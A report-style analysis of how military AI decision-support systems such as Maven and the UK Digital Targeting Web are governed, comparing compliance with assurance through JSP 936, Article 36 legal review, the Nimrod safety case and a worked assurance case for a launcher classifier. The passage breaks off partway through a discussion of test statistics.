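# Assurance and Compliance for Machine-Generated Judgements in Military Command and Control

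## Machine-generated judgements and the commanders who receive them

Military headquarters use software to draw conclusions from sensor and intelligence data, such as that an object in a drone video is a missile launcher, that a convoy will reach a bridge by morning, or that one aircraft suits a mission better than another. A machine-generated judgement is any conclusion, classification, forecast or recommendation that software produces and offers as a basis for a military decision. The United States and NATO already use systems that deliver these judgements in large numbers, and Britain is building one. US forces used theirs in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Assurance here means justified confidence that a stated claim about a system holds in its intended use. Compliance means demonstrated conformity with laws, policies, standards or procedures. Both depend on knowing what kind of judgement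 the software has produced and who handles it before anyone acts on it.

### Readings, inferences and recommendations

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the US Department of Defense and divides it into command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. The definition does not specify who or what performs either function, so an observer can record that software has taken over part of control without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

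A decision support system is software that processes data into assessments or options for a human decision-maker. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). With machine learning, developers no longer write the rules by hand but have the software derive patterns from large sets of data, so there may be no written rule to consult when an output looks odd.

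When a ground radar picks up a return from a large metal object, that return is a sensor reading. "Enemy tank" is an inference from the reading, and "engage it with the artillery battery to the south" is a recommended action. Only the inference and the recommendation are machine-generated judgements, and they can fail separately. A classifier can mistake a tractor for a tank even when the radar works perfectly. A correct classification can still lead to a bad recommendation, because the choice of weapon also depends on the commander's aims, the civilians nearby and the law. A map display can hide these distinctions, since the same icon may represent a measurement or a guess based on several other guesses.

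Wood and colleagues likewise treat intelligence processing and target recommendation separately, and argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The underlying models differ too. A computer-vision model labels part of an image, and a tester can score the label against what was there. A large language model, trained on very broad collections of text, writes summaries and proposals in prose. A tester cannot score a paragraph about the enemy's intentions as simply as an image label.

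### From sensor to commander

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a hypothetical case that helps trace a single judgement. A ground-based radar detects a suspected enemy tank. Software informs a commander that a reconnaissance drone is near enough to confirm it, the drone confirms the position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby. Each step contains several more, and public accounts of the Maven Smart System, the main US platform, describe many of them.

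Data collection comes first, and mostly happens without a person looking at the data. US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never reviewed because there were too few analysts. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from its satellites.

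Fusion software converts the different feeds into a common format and links readings that seem to belong to the same object. Staff see the result on a map, but not how the readings were matched. If the software wrongly merges two vehicles into one track, anyone using the map sees one object reported by two sources, which looks better supported than either sighting alone.

Next, a computer-vision model labels the object, and in Maven the label appears with a yellow box on the user's screen. The imagery analyst is usually the first person to see this judgement, alongside the source image, and can validate or reject it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces vision models for Maven, also feeds its detections into multiple other platforms, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. A label can therefore reach people who never open the image.

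A language model may then work on the labels instead of the pictures. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can process thousands of detections, identify patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. The model now reports the tank as part of a statement such as "an armoured unit is preparing to move". The analyst who reviews that statement is checking text at least two inferences removed from the radar data.

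Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how the last stages of targeting might run. The system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sourcing and an estimate of collateral damage. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only weapons already in the area. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The military lawyer and the commander then weigh the risk of escape against the added risk to civilians. Their figures came from software, and they may never have looked at the original imagery. In Maven, a user can order the strike from the same interface and watch its effects through the sensor feeds.

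Many machine-generated judgements never lead to a strike. Richard and colleagues describe systems that would propose new tasks for units after losses, or maintain a shared picture of the sea across changes of watch. The commander receives an allocation plan or a map, and the chain of inference behind it can be as long as the one behind a strike recommendation.

### Four present systems

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir, a data-analytics company, integrates the software. Maven produces object detections, a fused map of the battlefield and ranked strike options, and its language-model tools let users question the data in plain English. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every military service use it. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally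 approved acquisition with a place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Maven's judgements now reach far more people than specialist targeting cells. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, who put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands concerned.

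NATO bought its own version from Palantir in 2025, six months after outlining the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* ranks the purchase among the fastest in the alliance's history. The platform connects C2 systems across NATO and can run various AI models, including ones from Meta and the French company Mistral. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that NATO was installing it to improve understanding and decision-making in all its operational headquarters. It reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026); some accounts give an August date, which is the date of a later announcement. About 550 people have used it at the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's exercise headquarters in Norway, according to Military Strategy Magazine's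 *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

The Pentagon launched a newer US project, Agent Network, in June 2026. It uses AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps and choose which sources to query. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The department promised rigorous testing and said that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Supervising the agents may be harder than the announcement implies. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence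 security official from outside the programme, who said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

Britain's Digital Targeting Web is still in development. The government has committed to a minimum version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, and has announced £1 billion for the work, but POST warns that delays to the underlying digital infrastructure could hold it up. The web will link sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting). The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web* (2026), which sets out problems for industry to solve, calls for software that identifies targets from all available sources and presents them to users automatically. It also says humans should stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans would support decisions but not make them. The ministry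 probably meant the opposite, since the accompanying scenario has human operators validating AI outputs, but a supplier would need to confirm this.

### Who holds which role

Maven has several developers. Palantir integrates the platform, the NGA has produced vision models for it, and Anthropic's Claude supplied the language-model functions up to the time of CSIS's account. In 2026 a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The model that produces a commander's recommendations could therefore change without any change to the system's name on the screen.

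Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges those data against stated criteria. The fielding authority is the person or body that decides whether the system may be used and accepts the remaining risk. It typically sits outside the test organisation and weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. It may knowingly field a system with weaknesses because the need is urgent, so a decision to field a system does not show that it tested well.

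Two bodies approved NATO's Maven. The NATO Communications and Information Agency informed the alliance's military headquarters that the system met all its requirements, and the Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for NATO's classified network. A commander can learn something about the protection of the data from the board's clearance, but not how often the system labels a vehicle correctly.

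The operator works with the system directly, and the commander makes decisions based on its output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set in advance the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision support system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role, and that units be certified regularly.

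### Speed, scale and the force of advice

Much of the benefit to commanders is a reduction in clerical work. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that before such tools staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. A cell that small has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

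The Iran campaign showed the tempo in a real war. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and the total had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These averages do not show how long anyone considered a given target, because many people work in parallel. Some of the first day's targets may also have come from a list prepared in advance, which would fit with the second thousand taking several days.

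It is also unclear how much of the tempo Maven caused. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons use different baselines, and neither measures accuracy. The tempo also depends on the supply of aircraft and munitions, not only on the software.

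US Army leaders want units to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly and nobody checked anyone else's share, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

At that pace, software can determine much of a decision just by advising, without firing a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An object that the classifier misses never reaches the target list, so nobody makes a decision about it. The ranking determines what a busy staff looks at first. The commander chooses among the options on the screen, and the damage estimate beside each one feeds directly into the legal assessment.

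The Department of War responds that Agent Network leaves commanders in charge of every decision. That may well be right about authority, but it does not answer the objection, because a commander can have full authority and still have only the machine's account to go on. CSIS makes the stronger claim that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement. It supports this with productivity figures and gives no error rates.

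US policy on lethal autonomy has so far distinguished between systems that act and systems that advise. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. They want the Pentagon to add such systems to the directive, name an individual accountable for each engagement and require human review of every AI-generated target.

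## How assurance differs from compliance

Before a commander acts on a machine-generated judgement, someone should check whether everyone did what the rules require (compliance) and whether there is good reason to rely on the judgement in the current situation (assurance). An auditor can check most of compliance from records such as a signed approval, a training certificate and a dated test report. Assurance has to be judged by someone who understands the test results and knows the conditions the unit is working in today.

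British policy makes a similar distinction between governance and assurance. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines governance as the frameworks and processes that keep defence in line with its objectives and the law. It defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system.

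Assurance depends on how a judgement will be used. If a classifier's "enemy tank" labels are right nine times in ten, that may be reliable enough to send a drone for a second look but far from reliable enough to open fire, even though the compliance record would be the same for both uses.

### The four combinations

A hypothetical brigade headquarters uses a classifier to label vehicles in drone video. The rules require legal advice, a risk rating, a named responsible officer, approval at the right level, trained operators and a test report.

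When the brigade is both compliant and assured, it has all of these, and the tests are relevant to what it is doing. The testers used fresh footage from the same cameras over similar ground. They included tractors and fuel lorries, which are easy to mistake for military vehicles, and measured the errors at each range. The brigade uses the labels only within those ranges, to decide where to send a second drone.

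In January the brigade moves north with the classifier, which has been tested only on summer footage. The brigade still complies with every rule on the list, because the test report exists and the approval is still valid. But nobody knows how often the labels are right in snow, so the brigade is compliant without being assured. An inspector would pass the file, and staff may trust the labels more than they otherwise would because the file is complete.

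Engineers attached to the brigade notice the problem. They collect winter footage, retrain the classifier, test it properly and find that it works well. Then they load it onto the live network without a new risk rating or approval. The staff may now be justified in relying on the labels, but the brigade has no authority to use them and nobody has accepted the remaining risk. The engineers' evidence gives the fielding authority a good reason to approve the new version, but it does not replace the approval.

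A tired staff officer might paste intelligence reports into a public chatbot and brief the commander on its summary of the enemy's intentions. Nobody has approved or tested the chatbot for this use, and the officer may have leaked secrets. A ban would deal with this case faster than assurance work, because it can be enforced without measuring the chatbot's error rate.

### What JSP 936 requires

Actual rules require more than that list does. Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers some C2 applications, software that recognises objects in surveillance data, and decision support tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. It excludes common office tools only when the material they produce carries low risk. It uses "must" for requirements and "should"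 for recommended practice.

Some of the directive's requirements call for an act or a record, while others call for an argument that the system performs well enough. Most subjects have both kinds, as this selection shows. This report calls the directive's "operational design domain" the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, places, inputs and conditions for which someone makes claims about the system.

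| Subject | Met by doing or recording something | Needs an argument about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate, and record where all data came from | Show that the training algorithm and the data together produce the intended behaviour |
| Operating envelope | Define it and communicate it to operators and risk owners | Demonstrate performance across it, including edge cases, and safe behaviour outside it |
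| Risk | Rate each use and refer it to the right level for approval | Show that confidence in the system matches the reliance on it |
| Bought-in components | Document the provenance and legal compliance of the data | Argue convincingly that third-party software has not undermined confidence in the result |
| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour | Show that the update worked and did no damage elsewhere |
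| Use in service | Monitor the environment and the system at a suitable rate | Show that performance is still acceptable for the operation |

An inspector can verify the middle column with a checklist. Verifying the right-hand column takes technical judgement, because a project can produce a document titled "demonstration" that doesn't demonstrate what is required. A project that honestly meets every requirement in that column has already done much of its assurance. The brigade that moved north would have breached JSP 936, which requires monitoring whether the system is still within its envelope. Someone would have had to notice the snow and treat it as a significant change.

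Machine learning makes the performance arguments harder. In ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is often impossible with learned software, since no line of code corresponds to "recognise a tank". Projects must instead rely on testing and argument to show that the requirement is met. Where software replaces human planners, a project may argue that the risk is no greater than before, but this is convincing only if someone has measured how often the planners were wrong. For some applications the uncertainty will remain too great, and the directive forbids the use of AI in those cases.

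The duty to record a risk rating depends on a claim about performance. The Ministry of Defence requires a rating for every use, and the rating determines who must approve it. Uses rated critical go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or exceptionally to ministers. Those rated moderate or minor stay within the organisation concerned. Approval is based on the residual rating, which assumes that the controls are in place and working as intended. If a project lists "an analyst checks every label" as a control, but nobody has tested whether analysts catch wrong labels, an untested assumption lowers the rating, and a more junior person may approve the system.

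The split between "must" and "should" can also leave a commander with little help in weighing a single judgement. Project teams must demonstrate performance, but most of what would provide that help is only recommended: measures of uncertainty, explanations of outputs, alternative sources to compare with the software's advice, and an extra expert check on risky decisions. Teams must consider these measures and apply them as far as possible, but a team with a defensible reason could omit all of them and still meet the compulsory requirements.

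Compliance with JSP 936 is flexible in another respect. The Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it, provided that it assesses and manages the added risk. This is sensible for a young technology, but it means that a system described as "compliant with JSP 936" may have missed some requirements, with the reasons recorded by its managers. A fielding authority should ask for the list of tailored requirements first.

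### The directive in use

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and provide a yearly "Statement of AI Ethical Assurance", backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had such an officer, including the Army, the Royal Air Force and the Hydrographic Office. The Ministry of Defence concluded from their statements that its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Every statement listed the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as a challenge, and the ministry called it the most significant. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but work to turn the policy into usable guidance for particular systems was still under way.

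The title of the yearly statement could mislead a commander. The senior officers make sure that processes, escalation routes and trained people exist, but they are not responsible for system-level assurance and do not test or certify systems. A statement from the Army is therefore evidence of how the Army governs AI, but little evidence of whether a classifier in one of its headquarters can distinguish tanks from tractors. The Ministry of Defence also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but this finding is based on organisations' accounts of themselves, and the report includes no test results for any system.

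In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), an outside review of JSP 936, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the directive's requirements one by one and found eight areas where they are difficult to apply, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they regard JSP 936 as a sound foundation for governance that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. Because the review was a structured reading of the text, it shows where projects can expect difficulties but not how often they have occurred. It agrees with the senior officers' own account that the ministry has set out its requirements but lacks adequate means to show that it has met them.

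Part of the shortage is technical. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, points out that existing safety certification assumes deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. It adds that field conditions can differ from those in trials, which would undermine any argument that rests on testing alone. An enemy will also try to create such differences.

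Contracts are another weak point. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" once a system is in service, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this duty does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. A supplier who has not agreed to report a drop in accuracy has no contractual reason to look for one. The Defence AI Centre's 2026 *AI Practitioner's Handbook* should help project teams. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook's main message is that risks and obligations change over a system's life and need continuous management.

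### Legal review of new weapons

Whether international law permits the use of a new military technology is a separate question. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

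A reviewer first checks specific bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then general rules, including those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be directed at a particular military target. The reviewer considers the normal use that the state expects at the time of the review. Each state runs its own reviews and need not publish them. The question is legal, but the answer can depend on engineering evidence, because a reviewer cannot judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate without knowing how accurate it is.

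Whether any of this applies to decision support is disputed. The narrow reading follows the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, in which "means" generally refers to weapons and "methods" to the way people use them. On this reading, a ranked list of targets does not itself injure anyone, and a commander must still apply the law of targeting before anyone fires. A duty to review everything that informs an attack would also be too broad on this reading, because it would cover weather forecasts and binoculars.

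Supporters of a wider reading reply that "means or method" must add something to "weapon", or the drafters would not have included the words. Klaudia Klonowska argued in *Article 36* (2022) that the duty extends to AI decision support systems. A force that picks hundreds of targets a day from a machine-ranked list is arguably fighting by a new method, even if every bomb is old and lawful. The treaty article's purpose also favours this reading, because states agreed to look for illegality before they fight, and a flaw in target identification can lead to as many unlawful strikes as a flaw in a missile.

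The wider reading is more persuasive the closer the software is to the weapon. A tool that matches a target to a gun and passes on the coordinates is much harder to separate from the weapon system than a logistics planner is. Platforms such as Maven do both kinds of work, so a reviewer would have to examine them function by function, and do so again after changes that affect targeting.

JSP 936 requires British AI projects to get legal advice at the start and at relevant stages afterwards, whether or not the software counts as a means of warfare, which lawyers still dispute. Advice is weaker than a formal determination because it doesn't require anyone to rule that the system is lawful. Even a full Article 36 review would leave most of the assurance question open, since a classifier that is lawful to use can still misidentify a vehicle.

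### The Nimrod safety case

Compliance can leave so much open that requiring an assurance case for everything may seem appealing. An assurance case documents a set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Engineers write a type of assurance case called a safety case to show that a system is safe. Britain had one for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force also flew over Afghanistan.

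On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The danger came from design changes made many years before the crash, and the safety case was the Ministry of Defence's chance to find it.

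BAE Systems, the consultancy QinetiQ and the ministry's Nimrod integrated project team had produced that safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so in writing the case they documented a conclusion they already held. When BAE presented the work as complete, it had left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

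The Nimrod had a contract for a safety case, a safety case, an independent adviser and a sign-off, so every organisation involved could point to something it had done. It was compliant in form but not assured, and the safety case, which was meant to provide the assurance, had become one more item to comply with.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who operate the aircraft. He also warned against diagrams of claims and evidence that start from "the platform is safe" and then collect support for it. Anyone writing a case for a system as widely used as Maven could easily make the same mistake by assuming that wide use shows reliability, as 30 years of flying seemed to. Wide use is evidence of reliability only if somebody was recording the errors.

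A fielding authority can guard against assurance done only for compliance by asking questions that are hard to answer from paperwork alone. What did the work find that nobody knew before? Which hazards are still open, and who has accepted them? Has the independent reviewer read the underlying test reports? If the assurance case changed nothing about the system or how people use it, it may exist only because a rule required it.

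### The case for compliance

The Nimrod example also supports having rules. An assurance argument depends on the skill and honesty of its writers, who often want the system to enter service. A rule that hazards must be closed or formally accepted before sign-off is harder to evade, and it sets a minimum standard for careless and conscientious teams alike.

Compliance is also easier to check. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether a project kept its verification data separate from its training data. Judging whether the verification data resemble conditions on the next battlefield takes an expert, and British defence organisations report that they do not have enough experts. Where experts are scarce, a short list of enforceable duties may prevent more harm than requiring arguments that too few people are qualified to assess.

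Rules can also assign responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that Australian defence policy requires every function that uses AI to have an identifiable officer who is accountable for what it does and decides, and that nobody may shift that accountability onto a technology. No error rate, however low, can determine who must answer for a wrong strike.

The strongest reason for separating assurance from compliance is that legal duties cannot be traded against operational need. Assurance is a matter of degree, and a commander may reasonably accept a weaker case when the need is urgent. JSP 936 likewise recognises that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness. But an unlawful attack remains unlawful even if the classifier finds twice as many targets. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a similar distinction in an earlier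 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, under which officials could seek a waiver of the testing requirements for urgent military need, but not of the legal review. The directive did not define "urgent", so the waiver could have been used broadly.

### Must safeguards accelerate tempo?

One strategic principle of Britain's Digital Targeting Web is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", according to slides for an industry day in March 2026. The project's stated vision is to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster than they can", UK Defence Journal reports.

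The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, criticised this principle in August 2026. In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill write that it "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argue that technical assurance, legal review and security protocols are extra steps, which take time even when software performs them. They compare safeguards to friction, which slows a moving object.

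The two sides may be measuring different periods. One period runs from the start of a project until the system enters service, and here the team's position has respectable support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements, and expects clear and consistent assurance requirements to speed it up. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, also hold that effective assurance allows rapid integration. The senior officers' report warns that without proper assurance, forces may use a system too soon, while it is unsafe, or too late. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about how institutions behave, not on a measured comparison of projects with and without good assurance.

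RUSI is mainly concerned with the other interval, from detecting a target to acting on it. Whether assurance shortens this interval depends on how much checking the headquarters would otherwise do. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 detections and sends a drone to confirm each one, which takes six minutes per detection, or 600 minutes in total. Now suppose that good test evidence shows the labels to be reliable enough, for the use in question, in open ground by day, and that 80 of the detections meet those conditions. Sorting the detections takes half a minute each, or 50 minutes, and confirming the other 20 by drone takes 120, so the total falls to 170 minutes. For a headquarters that would otherwise confirm nothing, any safeguard adds time.

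RUSI's claim that safeguards slow things down "by their nature" is therefore too broad. Staff can do some of the work before the fighting starts, by agreeing protected sites, delegated authorities and the conditions in which a system may be used. The paper comes close to accepting this. It argues that with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to authorise most of them, and that ministers should either accept more risk or set more precise parameters in advance. Precise parameters are a safeguard, and they spare a junior commander from having to call headquarters.

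The principle's wording is harder to defend. If safeguards "must" accelerate tempo, then a check that takes time and stops an unlawful strike has failed. This conflicts with JSP 936, which requires the ministry to halt development or deployment when a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, and to reject AI where the uncertainty is too great. A supplier who took the slide literally could also conclude that the customer would welcome the removal of any slow check. Another of the project's principles quoted by RUSI, "automation by default, human by exception", would encourage that conclusion.

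The team may have meant only that safeguards should be designed in early so that they do not cause avoidable delay. Officials elsewhere in the ministry told RUSI that they wanted to increase the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality", which is a more defensible aim. Some practitioners went further than the slide and doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards at all, since Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. Their complaint about unequal burdens is understandable, but an enemy's violations do not release British forces from their duties to civilians.

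RUSI accepts that there is little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were sufficient. It points to more than 2,000 civilian deaths in the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and judges that digital systems appear to enable action at that speed and scale. But it also accepts that the effect of these systems on the death toll is hard to separate from the effect of the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian protection offices. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that many militaries are under pressure to buy and deploy AI faster while they are still trying out different ways to assure its lawfulness, safety and reliability.

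The Digital Targeting Web team could test its principle in an exercise. Staff would work through the same detections with and without each safeguard, while observers recorded the time taken and the errors that got through. A check that takes four minutes and catches a school bus misidentified as a target is worth keeping, even though it slows the cycle. If a check takes that long and catches nothing, the team should look for a faster way to do it or ask whether the law requires it at all.

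## Writing an assurance case for one kind of judgement

The assurance case comes from safety engineering. In the 1970s, developers of hazardous systems began to write "structured safety cases", which had to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument around claims based on evidence, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). They also devised notations for drawing the argument, including Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the main claim, the claims that support it and the evidence for each. Standards and regulations now require assurance cases in carmaking, rail signalling, nuclear power and defence, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to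 an AI-enabled simulation of UK airspace.

An assurance case needs claims, evidence and an argument, and Richard and colleagues describe what happens when one is missing. Claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence. Evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing, which produces records that don't inform anyone's decision. Claims and evidence without a sound argument look like assurance, but nobody has examined whether the test results apply to the system in use.

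### Name the judgement and the decision it feeds

Suppose a brigade faces an enemy that hides truck-mounted missile launchers. The brigade's drones film the ground ahead, and software reports each vehicle in the video as "launcher" or "not a launcher". The watch officer sends a second drone to look more closely at any vehicle reported as "launcher", but nobody looks again at those reported as "not a launcher".

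The assurance case for this invented launcher system covers only that report and that decision. If the brigade later wants to fire based on the report alone, it needs a new case. Naming the decision also shows which error matters most. Here it is a missed launcher, because no later step would catch it.

### State the operating envelope

The launcher system's envelope covers two named types of launcher, with or without netting, on farmland and scrub in daylight, without rain or snow. The video must come from the brigade's own drone camera at a range of up to three kilometres, and must be no more than ten minutes old when the watch officer reads the report. The age limit is needed because a report on older video may correctly describe a launcher that has since driven away.

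Developers of self-driving cars also define such envelopes and can list weather, road types and speeds in advance. Richard and colleagues point out that military operations are harder to describe this way because an adversary contests them. For example, an enemy who learns that the system works only in open country will park its vehicles in the woods.

The limits have to be enforced as well as written down. The Ministry of Defence requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, and the constraints may apply to place, time or function. The brigade's engineers could make the software withhold its report when the range exceeds three kilometres or the video is too old. They can't do the same for new kinds of netting, so people have to watch for those.

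### Write a claim that could prove false

"The system is reliable" is a poor claim because no test result could contradict it. If the system missed half the launchers in a wood, its supplier could reply that it was never meant for woods. The brigade's team writes this instead:

*Version 4.2, used within its envelope (farmland and scrub, by day, the brigade's own camera at up to three kilometres, video no more than ten minutes old), reports "not a launcher" for at most 1 in 100 launchers of the two named types.*

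A tester who shows the system 100 such launchers and counts ten misses has good grounds to reject this claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other physical systems, recommends similar detail, including the software version, the tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable.

The figure of 1 in 100 should come from the commander's needs, and the team should settle it before seeing any results. The team needs a separate claim about false alarms, for example that the system reports at most 1 in 20 other vehicles as launchers. Otherwise a system that called every vehicle a launcher would pass, since it would never miss one. Even with both rates, the share of "launcher" reports that are right depends on how common launchers are in the area.

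The claim about missed launchers rests on three others, shown here with the evidence for each:

```
Within its envelope, the system misses at most 1 launcher in 100
|
|-- A. It misses at most 1 in 100 under test conditions
|     |-- Testers knew what each vehicle was   [ground survey]
|     |-- There were enough independent trials [trial log]
|
|-- B. Test conditions match the brigade's use
|     |-- Same software, camera and data link  [equipment records]
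|     |-- Launchers look as the enemy's would  [intelligence report]
|
|-- C. Staff stop relying on it outside its envelope
      |-- They notice the limits in practice   [exercise results]
```

### List the evidence

For each claim at the bottom of the tree, the team lists its evidence and who produced it. The Ministry of Defence reserves one set of data for a separate verification team, and recommends collecting it separately from the training data where possible. It also notes that data may need to include more examples of a rare class than the real world would supply. Launchers, for example, are rare enough that a week of ordinary video might show 5,000 vehicles and only 12 launchers, and only those 12 count as trials of the claim about misses.

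Bloomfield and Rushby add that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, P(e|c), with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, P(e|not c):

[P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)]

The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the supplier shows the system 20 clear photographs of launchers in the open, and it recognises them all. A system that meets the claim would very probably pass this demonstration, but so would a system that fails whenever a launcher is under netting. The two probabilities are almost equal, so the demonstration provides almost no evidence about netted launchers. A rough estimate of "low", "medium" or "high" for each probability is usually enough to identify weak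 evidence like this, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers into the formula.

### What a clean run of trials can support

Suppose the testers then run 300 trials with launchers and the system misses none. The best single estimate of its miss rate is zero, but a system with a small miss rate could have missed none in 300 trials by luck.

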